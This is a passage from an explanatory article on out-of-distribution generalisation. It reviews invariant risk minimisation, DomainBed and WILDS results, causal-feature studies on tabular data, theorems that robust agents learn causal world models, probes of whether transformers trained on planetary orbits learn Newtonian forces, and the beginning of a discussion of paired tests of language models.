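| C-DANN | The same, within each class | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of images from two environments | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | Practises generalising between training environments | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |

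No method beat ordinary training by more than 0.9 percentage points on average, however the settings were chosen. IRM was ahead only with the oracle, and only because of Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2% compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ordinary training 70.7%.

Without the oracle, IRM's lead on Colored MNIST shrank or disappeared. With the first method of choosing settings, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. This method favours networks that use colour, because they do better on the training environments. With the second method, IRM scored 36.3% and ordinary training scored 34.2%.

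Ordinary training in DomainBed also beat the best published results Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found for four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. They suspect the reasons were a larger network, careful tuning and stronger data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). They describe augmentation as a way to remove features, since training on the same object in random colours makes a network less likely to rely on colour. They add that other methods might also improve with these techniques, so the result doesn't refute the earlier papers.

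An average over environments can hide a failure in one of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on the two Colored MNIST environments where colour usually agrees with the label and badly on the one where it usually disagrees. Adding a fourth environment where colour agreed with the label 70% of the time left a large gap between the worst and the median accuracy. The gap was much smaller when colour disagreed with the label 80% of the time in the added environment. More varied training data can therefore provide some of the robustness to shifts that invariant training is meant to provide.

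### WILDS and later comparisons

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that their datasets were realistic. They point out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would probably just label a few. WILDS, a later benchmark, has ten datasets from practical applications, such as satellite images and microscope images of tissue. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), methods that excel on artificial tasks still have substantial performance gaps on these natural shifts.

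*A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compared published results on WILDS for IRM, group DRO, CORAL and several newer methods, and found that most performed about as well as ordinary training. The paper's own method beat ordinary training on almost all the datasets and the best earlier method on three of four. However, the other methods' results came from a public leaderboard and an earlier paper, so, unlike DomainBed, this comparison didn't equalise tuning across methods.

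### Causal features in 16 tables

Invariant training can fail on images either because it didn't find the invariant features or because those features don't predict well enough. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, largely avoided this ambiguity by selecting the features by hand. They used tables of personal data for 16 prediction tasks, with targets such as income, voting, diabetes and readmission to hospital. In most of the tables, each column has a clear meaning, so they could consult medical and social research about whether it influences the target.

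For the diabetes task, the environments are groups of people defined by race, and the table has 25 features. Nastl and Hardt sorted them as follows:

- Four are causal, meaning that they almost certainly influence diabetes and diabetes is unlikely to influence them. These are education, former smoking, sex and marital status.
- Another 13 are only arguably causal. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also increase weight.
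- Six are anti-causal, or probable effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure and heart disease.

They trained decision-tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift on each set of features. They tuned the settings on familiar data only, then tested each model in a new environment.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only causal ones, in both familiar and new environments. Restricting models to causal features didn't reduce the loss of accuracy between environments either. Models that also used the arguably causal features did better than those that used only strictly causal ones, and adding effects of the target to its causes also improved accuracy in the new environment. IRM and V-REx need at least two training environments, so Nastl and Hardt could run them on only eight tasks. They typically did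 no better than standard models restricted to the causal or arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction and other causal discovery methods didn't find better feature sets than the ones the researchers had chosen.

These results don't contradict the theorem that causal coefficients have the smallest worst-case error. The theorem assumes that the table contains every direct cause, that the target's equation stays the same and that the features may change by any amount. Nastl and Hardt conclude that real tables of this kind are unlikely to meet these assumptions. In their simulations, causal features predicted best only after a strong shift.

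Nastl and Hardt's study is better evidence about the causes that experts can confidently name than about the complete set of causes. For predicting deaths in hospital, they counted five of 7,491 features as causal, which surely omits many real causes. Omitting a cause can make the relationship between the remaining causes and the outcome unstable. The arguably causal set, with 1,445 features, is more complete but may include variables that don't influence the outcome.

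### Why extra features can make predictions more stable

In *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues attribute these findings to hidden causes whose distribution changes between environments. A feature that neither influences the target nor results from it may still contain information about such a cause.

An invented example shows how a non-causal feature can help. Let $Y = X + H$, where $X$ is a measured cause and $H$ a hidden one, and let $W = H + N$ be a measured sign of $H$ that has no influence on $Y$. $X$, $H$ and $N$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1 in the training environment. The best predictor that uses only the measured cause is $X$, with a mean squared error of 1. The best predictor that uses both features is $X + \tfrac12 W$, with an error of 0.5. If the mean of $H$ rises to 2 in a new environment, the errors become 5 and 1.5. Adding $W$ made the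 predictions more accurate in both environments and reduced the loss of accuracy from one to the other, as in the study by Nastl and Hardt.

Reddy and colleagues split the information that a prediction $\hat Y$ contains about the target into several parts. A shorter, equivalent form of their equation is

$$I(Y; \hat Y) = I(\Phi; Y \mid E) + I(Y; E) - I(Y; E \mid \Phi) - I(\Phi; Y \mid \hat Y),$$

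where $\Phi$ is the representation, $E$ the environment and $I$ mutual information. The first term is how much the features reveal about the target within an environment. The second depends only on the data. The third is how much the relationship between features and target varies across environments, and IRM's constraint requires it to be zero. The last is information that the classifier fails to use. Forcing the third term to zero can reduce the first by more. Signs of a hidden cause, such as $W$, raise the first term and lower the third.

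Reddy and colleagues also report that, in new environments, an ensemble of boosted decision trees reached 69.9% accuracy with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. Its accuracy fell by 11.3 points with causal features and by about 8 with either larger set. For three of the five methods, including group DRO and an ordinary neural network, the arguably causal features did slightly better than all features. The highest accuracy was 64.9% for IRM and 63.5% for V-REx, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary neural network.

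Invariance may still help researchers find causes when it doesn't improve predictions. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that make a positive prediction only when a few yes-or-no rules all hold. Its method adds a rule only if the cases it newly excludes have the same mix of labels in every environment. If the causes combine in this way, the method can find them without testing every set of candidate causes. On real datasets, it tended to identify more causes than the same kind of classifier without the invariance test.

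### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* plots many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data, and shows that the points often lie close to a rising line. This was true of variants of the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and of satellite and wildlife images from WILDS. The models that do best on familiar data usually also do best on shifted data, although their accuracy can still drop.

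A model that relies on shortcuts should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on shifted data, so many researchers took the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern comes from the choice of test data, because many popular benchmarks don't contain changes in spurious features large enough to harm a model that uses them. Such benchmarks can't show whether a model relies on spurious features, though researchers use them to test this.

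The cows and camels example shows how this can happen. Suppose a rule based on shape is right 80% of the time everywhere, while a rule based on grass is right 85% of the time in training and 82% of the time in the test environment. The shortcut then ranks above the invariant feature on the benchmark, as accuracy on familiar data would predict. The ranking reverses only if the grass rule's accuracy falls below 80%.

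*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a reliable test of this kind requires the correlation between the non-causal features and the label to reverse in the shifted data, or to become weak enough compared with the noise. Benchmarks with such a reversal don't show a strong rising line when models' accuracy on the shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on the original distribution. A clear line is therefore a warning that a benchmark may not penalise shortcuts, and researchers can check for it before using the benchmark to compare methods.

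If the objection is right, benchmarks such as DomainBed provide little evidence about how well invariant training handles harmful shortcuts. But invariant training might still not beat ordinary training on better benchmarks. Mild shifts also occur in practice, and a developer who expects one has good reason to keep a feature that remains useful. Discarding features reduced accuracy on all 16 of the tables that Nastl and Hardt used, which describe real groups of people.

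Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on shifted data too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method that searches shifted test data for examples on which this pattern fails. In widely used benchmarks, they found subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some of these subsets contained over half of the shifted test data.

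A rising line can hide such a large reversal. For example, suppose two models score 80% and 90% on familiar data. On 55% of the shifted examples, the first scores 70% and the second 66%. On the other 45%, the first scores 60% and the second 80%. The second model scores higher overall, 72.3% to 65.5%, although it scores lower on the larger group of examples.

A search through enough subsets will find some reversals by chance, so the examples in a subset need to share something besides the reversal. The researchers describe their subsets as semantically coherent, which suggests that the examples in each share recognisable content. A developer could then check whether a planned use involves many such examples, which average accuracy alone wouldn't reveal.

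### When a few labels from the new environment are available

The comparisons so far assume that developers have no labelled data from the new environment. But a hospital that adopts a model can often label a few of its own cases. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, calculate when knowledge of causes helps in this situation.

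Their example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two symptoms, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4.$$

All noise terms and both causes have variance 1. In a new population of patients, both causes and the first symptom shift by $t$. The first symptom might look different because the patients have different skin tones. The second symptom keeps the same relationship to the disease. The table gives the mean squared error in the new population for predictors trained on plentiful data from the old one.

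| Features used | Error | $t = 0$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause only | $2 + t^2$ | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four features | $1/3 + t^2/9$ | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The model with all four features gives the shifted symptom a weight of 1/3, so the shift moves its predictions by $t/3$ and adds $t^2/9$ to the error. It is the best of the four models for shifts below about 1.2, and it beats the causes-only model up to about 2.4. The best invariant model includes a symptom, because an effect of the target helps prediction if its relationship to the target stays the same.

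Now suppose the training data come from two populations that differ only in the first cause. Invariant causal prediction then returns $X_1$ alone, which is correctly identified as a cause, but the resulting predictor is the worst in the table because the other cause also shifts in the new population. IRM, V-REx and group DRO all give the four-feature model, since the training data don't show that the first symptom is unstable.

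The training data do narrow the choice to the eight sets that contain $X_1$. A few labelled cases from the new population can then help to choose among them. Kostin and colleagues prove that this works if the best candidate's error in the new population is lower than the others' by more than about

$$\frac{\log M}{n},$$

where $M$ is the number of candidates and $n$ the number of labelled cases from the new population. With 20 labelled cases, this is about 0.1 for eight candidates and 0.3 for 512, up to a constant factor. The theorem concerns linear predictors. It also requires plenty of data from the old environments, a best candidate that is itself accurate enough, and somewhat more labelled cases than there are features.

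If the gap is smaller, there may be too few labelled cases to tell a good candidate from a bad one. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem in general, even with only two candidates and unlimited data from the old environments. If $n$ is below a constant divided by the gap $\Delta$, then for every method there are distributions on which it has a fixed chance of an error at least $\Delta/8$ above the best possible.

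Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases can require a much larger gap, of about $\sqrt{(\log M)/n}$. With two candidates and 100 labelled cases, this is 0.08 instead of 0.007. The procedure that Kostin and colleagues propose is more careful:

1. Train a model on half of the labelled cases from the new environment. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ too much from this model's. If none remains, use this model.
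2. Combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, using the other half of the labelled cases. Discard any candidate that is too far from the average, and repeat until nothing changes.

The first step protects against candidates that are worse than a model trained only on the new data. The second step uses an average because its error approaches the best candidate's error faster than a single selected candidate's error would.

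In simulations of the skin-cancer example, the procedure chose the model with all features when the shift was small and the best invariant model when the shift was large. At intermediate shifts, it couldn't reliably reject the unstable candidates with four labelled cases, but it did much better with eight. Large shifts make the choice easier because the errors of the unstable candidates grow with $t^2$.

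Kostin and colleagues also used data from a light tunnel, a real device with lamps, filters and sensors whose causal structure is known. They trained linear models to predict one sensor's reading from the other variables in three environments with 10,000 measurements each, then tested them after a new intervention that caused a strong shift. Ordinary training on the pooled data had the highest error. Anchor regression and invariant causal prediction, which used no data from the new environment, had lower errors. The new procedure had a low error with few labelled measurements, and it kept an advantage over simple selection as more were added. Invariance therefore beat ordinary training on a real shift, although the experimenters controlled the device and chose the test intervention.

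Results on gene activity in human cells were less favourable. Kostin and colleagues tried to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others, using cells in which experimenters had suppressed various genes. Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of features, probably because many unmeasured genes influence the measured ones, so it could only predict a constant. The researchers had to use all 512 possible sets as candidates, which amounts to having no causal knowledge.

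### Large pretrained models

DomainBed already used networks pretrained on ImageNet. CLIP takes pretraining much further by learning from a very large number of images and their captions. It has one network for images and another for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar representations. A user can then classify a photograph without further training by comparing its representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel".

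CLIP often does well on shifted data, which may be partly because its training images, collected from the web, probably included sketches, cartoons and cows on beaches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed's protocol for not addressing what pretrained networks have already learned, which could leak information about the test environment. A comparison that starts from CLIP therefore measures how well a method preserves or uses this earlier learning, as well as how well it generalises from the training environments.

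Pretraining can also make the choice of training objective matter less. Kostin and colleagues kept CLIP fixed and trained linear models on its 512 output features to estimate lamp brightness from pictures of the light tunnel. Ordinary training, IRM and group DRO gave very similar models, all with high errors after a shift. The researchers think this happened because the training environments were too alike and the features were rich enough to fit all of them. Their own procedure combined 21 such models with a few labelled pictures from the new environment. It was the only one that did about as well as the better of two alternatives, the best of the 21 models and a model trained on the new pictures. Simply selecting one of the 21 models sometimes did worse than training only on the new pictures.

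Others try to build invariance into CLIP itself. In *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues divide a caption's words into those that name the class, such as "cow", and those that describe the environment, such as "beach". They remove the environment words and continue CLIP's training, pairing images with their own shortened captions and with shortened captions swapped from other images of the same class. CLIP's original training rewards the image network for representing the beach if the caption mentions it, while the shortened captions reward it for representing only the cow.

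Chen, Xiao and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this training is equivalent to IRM, and they report substantial improvements on shifted data. The proof's assumptions include unlimited training pairs and a clean separation between what determines the class and what determines the environment. The method also needs lists of class words and environment words, which specify what the model should ignore. IRM has to infer this from differences between environments.

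Pretraining doesn't remove the need to test for shortcuts. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says researchers tend to assume that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy after deployment, but argues that models need more protection against spurious correlations in some critical situations.

### Where invariance has helped and where it has cost accuracy

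Invariant methods have beaten ordinary training mainly when a feature that was useful in training became misleading or shifted strongly. This happened on Colored MNIST, in the text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, and in the light tunnel. In the first two, the researchers designed the shortcut to vary in strength between training environments. IRM's clear advantage on Colored MNIST in DomainBed also depended on settings chosen with data from the test environment.

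Invariance has usually reduced accuracy when shifts were mild, when important causes were missing from the data, or when non-causal features remained reliable. All three conditions probably apply to many of the tabular datasets that Nastl and Hardt studied. The invariance penalty can also reduce accuracy when there is no obvious shortcut for it to target. On DomainNet, the largest image collection in DomainBed, IRM reached 35.7% accuracy and ordinary training 41.2% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the training environments.

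A developer who has no data from the new environment must therefore decide how bad a shift to prepare for. In the skin-cancer example, the best invariant model has an error of 0.5 whatever the shift, compared with 0.33 for the full model if nothing changes. Choosing the invariant model protects against large shifts but adds 0.17 to the error if there is no shift. With a few labelled cases, the developer can estimate whether the protection justifies the extra error. If the developer already knows which feature is spurious, retraining the model without it may be easier than searching for everything that is invariant.

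## Does success on shifted data show that a model has learned causal structure?

Nastl and Hardt's models did best in new environments when they used every feature, including effects of the target. Success on a few shifts therefore doesn't require causal knowledge. However, Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that does almost as well as possible under a very large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Their theorem infers what an agent has learned from its performance under shifts, whereas invariant causal prediction infers causes from data.

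### Regret and local interventions

An agent here is anything that makes a decision based on what it observes, such as a doctor who chooses a treatment or a classifier that chooses a label. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule that links observations to decisions, and its utility $U$ measures how good the outcome is. Regret is the expected utility that the agent loses by not following the best policy $\pi^*$ for the environment it is in:

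$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

The shifts in the theorem are local interventions, which replace the value of a variable with a function of that value alone. Examples are curing a disease in everyone, adding 5 to every sensor reading, and swapping "yes" and "no". Other interventions can make one variable depend on another, but which of these are possible depends on the causal structure, because making a cause depend on its own effect would create a loop. Local interventions make sense for any causal structure, so the proof doesn't assume the structure it recovers.

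The set also includes interventions that hide some of the agent's observations. It includes mixtures too, which apply one intervention with probability $q$ and another otherwise. Mixtures make the set very large, because mixing interventions that fix every variable can produce any distribution over the environment's variables.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that influence its utility. A diagnosis meets this condition, but the actions of a robot that moves objects do not.
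2. Some change in the distribution of the environment's variables changes the best policy. Otherwise the agent could follow one policy everywhere without knowing anything about the environment.

If the agent has zero regret under every shift in the set, its policies almost always determine the complete causal model of the variables that influence its utility, including variables it never observes. If its regret is at most $\delta$, its policies determine an approximate model, and for small $\delta$ the errors in that model's probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$. The approximate model may lack weak causal links, but it contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

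### Reading a causal model from decisions

The proof gives a procedure for recovering the model from the agent's decisions. Richens and Everitt illustrate their setting with a doctor who decides whether to give pain relief to patients who may have two diseases that nobody can observe directly. The following numbers are invented. Pain relief has a harm of 1, and a benefit of 2 for each disease the patient has. The first disease raises the risk of the second from 25% to 50%. An investigator knows the benefits and the harm but not the risks, and sees only what the doctor decides for each population of patients.

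1. The investigator considers a population in which everyone is free of the first disease. Because 25% have the second, the average net benefit of pain relief is $2 \times 0.25 - 1 = -0.5$. A doctor with zero regret withholds it.
2. The investigator chooses a second population in which the net benefit is known and the decision is different. If everyone has only the first disease, the net benefit is 1 and the doctor gives pain relief.
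3. The investigator mixes the two populations, with a share $q$ from the first. The doctor gives pain relief when $q$ is small and stops when $q$ passes $2/3$, where the average net benefit is zero.
4. If $p$ is the unknown risk of the second disease, the switch happens where $q(2p - 1) + (1 - q) = 0$. With $q = 2/3$, this gives $p = 0.25$.

The investigator then repeats the procedure for a population in which everyone has the first disease. The net benefit is now $1 + 2p$. The comparison population has neither disease, and its net benefit is −1. The doctor switches at $q = 1/3$, so $p = 0.5$. The risk differs between the two cases, so the first disease influences the second. Repeating the procedure with the diseases swapped shows that the second doesn't influence the first. In a longer chain of causes, the investigator starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works backwards,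 using the probabilities already recovered.

A doctor with some regret may switch too early or too late. If regret can reach 0.1, the first switch can happen anywhere between $q = 0.60$ and $q = 0.73$. The investigator's estimate of the 25% risk then lies between 17% and 32%, and the estimate of the 50% risk between 36% and 67%. These ranges don't overlap, so the estimates are still in the right order. If regret can reach 0.2, the ranges widen to 6% to 38% and 25% to 88%. They now overlap, so the investigator could miss the causal link.

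Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random between two decisions whenever the worse one stayed within the permitted regret. When that limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the method still found the right direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents' decisions were calculated rather than produced by trained networks, and the method had to choose between only two causal structures.

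### What "almost all" excludes

The theorem holds only for "almost all" environments because some variables can affect an agent's utility without ever affecting its best decision. In Richens and Everitt's counterexample, $X$ sets the variance of $Y$, which has a mean of 0, and the utility is $U = D + Y$, where $D$ is the decision. Changing $X$ changes how much the utility varies but not its average, so the agent's decisions carry no information about $X$.

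This example also violates the second assumption, because the best decision is the same under every distribution. We can fix this by setting $U = DW + Y$, where $D$ is 0 or 1 and $W$ is another variable that can be 1 or −1. The best decision now depends on $W$, but still not on $Y$ or anything that causes $Y$.

Such cases require $Y$ to have exactly the same effect on utility whatever the agent decides. This would happen with probability zero if the numbers that define an environment were drawn from a smooth distribution, but those of real environments need not be. For example, the price of hospital parking may affect patients' welfare but not which drug a doctor should prescribe, in which case the doctor can be perfectly robust without knowing what causes the price to change.

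### Do real tests meet the conditions?

The agent in the theorem knows which shift has occurred and can adapt its policy to it. The forum post *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* objects that this is unnatural, since real agents have to work out what has changed from their observations. In a comment on the post, one of the paper's authors replies that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder. The theorem also covers an agent that succeeds without a description of the shift, because that agent could be given one, ignore it and still succeed.

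The reply is correct, but few agents could satisfy the condition without that description. Suppose the doctor doesn't know whether patients have both diseases or neither, and has no evidence either way. Giving pain relief to everyone has a regret of 1 if the patients are healthy, and giving it to no one has a regret of 3 if they have both diseases. Even a doctor who chooses at random, with the best possible odds, still has a regret of 0.75.

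Invariant predictors have the same problem. In the earlier three-variable example, the predictor that uses only the cause $X_1$ keeps its error of 1 when the effect $X_2$ reverses its sign. But a predictor fitted to the reversed data could give $X_2$ a negative weight and reduce the error to 0.5, so the invariant predictor's regret is not low. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the fixed models that tests such as DomainBed usually evaluate, which apply the same rule everywhere.

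The theorem also requires low regret under interventions on every variable that matters, including hidden ones, but most benchmarks have only a handful of environments. If the doctor were tested only on populations free of the first disease, the doctor's decisions would reveal the risk of the second disease in those populations but not whether the first disease affects that risk. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still requires some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

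The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment is less important. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the theorem without this assumption. This version covers agents such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products.

Even an agent that meets all the conditions needn't contain a causal model. The theorem establishes that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's policies. A long table listing the best decision for each of thousands of shifts would also allow an approximate reconstruction, although no part of the table represents a cause. The forum post compares this to a classic result in decision theory. If a person's bets satisfy certain consistency rules, an observer can work out a utility function that describes the bets, but the person may never have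 calculated one. The post adds that the reconstructed model depends on which variables the investigator chose to ask about, and that the agent may divide up the world differently.

The theorem implies that, whatever happens inside the agent, a training algorithm can produce low-regret policies for all these shifts only if its training data and built-in assumptions contain enough information to identify the causal model. Often they don't, because data from a single environment usually don't reveal whether a feature causes the label or the label causes the feature. No algorithm can then guarantee low regret under shifts in both the feature and the label without further assumptions or more data. Unlabelled examples from the new environments can sometimes help. For example, if a shift in label frequencies also changes the distribution of the feature, the label probably influences the feature.

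### New goals and new environments

A related theorem concerns agents that can achieve many different goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a table of transition probabilities, which give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A goal can consist of up to $n$ steps that the agent has to complete in order, or of a choice between several such sequences. The agent's failure rate is $\delta$ if it achieves every goal with at least $1 - \delta$ times the highest possible probability. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ with

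$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again works by finding the point at which a choice flips. Suppose that a robot's gripper picks up a box with probability 0.7. The robot must make 100 attempts, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, succeeding at most $k$ times or succeeding more than $k$ times. The best choice is "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 69 and "at most $k$" from 70 onwards, so the switch reveals the probability of 0.7. A goal with 100 attempts takes 201 steps in this framework. With a failure rate of 10%, the formula limits the error in the estimated probability to about 0.05.

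Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy, even if optimal, may not constrain the transition probabilities at all. For agents that plan further ahead, the method can work even when the premises are false. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. An agent that randomises must still learn about its environment, though the recovered model is less accurate. As with the causal theorem, the model can be recovered from the policy, but the agent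 might not use it to plan.

Handling new environments requires more knowledge than handling new goals. For example, suppose that pressing a button turns on two lamps with probability 0.8 and otherwise turns on neither. To achieve goals involving the lamps, an agent needs to know this probability, but not how the lamps are wired. Then a technician removes the first lamp. The second lamp stops working if it drew its current through the first, but still works if the first drew its current through the second. The transition probabilities before the change were the same in both cases, so the agent can't use them to predict whether the second lamp will work.

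Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change in the same time step. The transition probabilities are usually compatible with either variable causing the other. These probabilities do contain some causal information, such as the effects of the agent's own actions.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses planetary orbits to study whether trained networks learn such structure in practice. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on masses and distance, and his laws also apply to many other problems.

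Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in solar systems it had not seen with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. To find out whether it had learned more than the shapes of orbits, they used a method they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when a few examples are compatible with many. The probe has four steps:

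1. Choose a world model to test. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small datasets in which the output is a simple function of the state. For the orbits, there were 100 datasets with 100 examples each.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset and record its predictions for new inputs.
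4. Compare these predictions with those of a reference model that receives the true state.

The copies of the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones. If the network had organised what it learned around the Newtonian state, the copies would have made similar predictions for inputs with similar states.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force on each planet. It did badly on our solar system after training on 1% of the true forces. They then trained it on forces from about 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Searches on five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three didn't contain distance. The same search recovered the correct law from the predictions of the reference model.

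A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so positions alone don't reveal how strong the force is. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force measurements from each test orbit in the training data. In another check, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong. The formulas themselves are weak evidence of what the network learned, because this kind of search returns a formula even if the predictions are mostly noise. They show that the predicted forces didn't follow Newton's law, but not that the network had learned five laws of its own.

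The probe gave similar results for Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. About 90% or more of the trained networks' top-ranked moves were legal. But when Vafa and colleagues trained copies on new tasks that depended only on the position, the copies often treated identical positions differently. On a scale from 0 (no better than uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike, about the same as one without that training. The networks also tended to confuse different positions that allowed the same next moves. Predicting a legal move doesn't require distinguishing these positions, so the original task did little to train the networks to do so.

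These results don't contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem. The test orbits came from the same distribution as the training orbits, so the high accuracy is not evidence of low regret under interventions. The probe also measures how a network learns a new task, and a network could contain information about forces that a short period of further training fails to use.

### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to two features of the original experiment. The first is that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so the network started training with no information about which intervals were neighbours. A linear probe of the trained network recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and nearby points were badly scrambled. A network that can't represent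 positions accurately can't calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to past positions during training, so that it learned to tolerate its own small errors. With the best settings for each approach, this network predicted orbits more accurately than one that used symbols. But it still didn't represent forces precisely until they also changed the second feature, the number of past positions it could use.

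| Past positions available | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. With two, it sees too little of the orbit to fit an ellipse reliably, but it can estimate the planet's velocity and work out how gravity will change that velocity. Two positions were enough because every simulated star had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data the masses varied, and two positions wouldn't have revealed how strongly a star attracts its planets. Limiting the input to two positions may therefore not work on the original problem. The evidence also comes from linear probes, which can detect information about forces even if the networks don't use it.

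The networks that had access to more positions predicted orbits more accurately but represented forces less precisely. Choosing the network with the lowest error on familiar orbits would therefore have favoured Kepler's approach over Newton's. An intervention, such as a collision that suddenly changed a planet's velocity, could distinguish the two. A network that fitted one ellipse to positions from before and after the collision would predict the wrong path, while one that calculated forces from the latest positions would soon be right again. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models will do better on unfamiliar trajectories.

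## Do large language models keep their answers and conduct when only the setting changes?

It is often unclear whether a question is out-of-distribution for a large language model. The model's training data includes much of the text on the internet. Nobody has sorted this data into environments, and few people outside the company that trained the model can examine it. Like CLIP's training images, the text probably covers many unusual cases, and it may also contain the test questions. In contrast, the researchers who trained networks on planetary orbits simulated all the data, so they knew exactly what it contained.

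Spurious features are also harder to identify in models pretrained on images and text. With a small dataset, researchers can check which recorded attributes tend to occur with a label. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* that these pretrained models have no single target label, and that labelling every possible spurious feature in their training data is impractical.

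A paired test avoids both problems. Researchers take a question, change something that should not matter, such as a name or the background of a picture, and hold the rest fixed. They count how often the model gets one version right and the other wrong. They don't need to know the training distribution, because they compare the model's two answers with each other.

Counting pairs also reveals changes that average accuracy can hide. If a model answers 90% of the original questions and 90% of the edited ones correctly, its accuracy is the same, but anywhere from 0% to 20% of the pairs could have one right and one wrong answer.

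Some of these differences may be due to chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model answers a question correctly on 90% of tries, two tries with identical wording will differ in correctness 18% of the time. Researchers therefore have to repeat each version several times before they attribute a difference to the edit. They also have to judge which edits should not matter. A model that passes may still fail on edits that nobody tried.

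### From maths problems to easy questions

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this kind, turned school maths problems into templates and filled in different names and numbers. Models of the time became less accurate when only the numbers changed, although the method of solution stayed the same.

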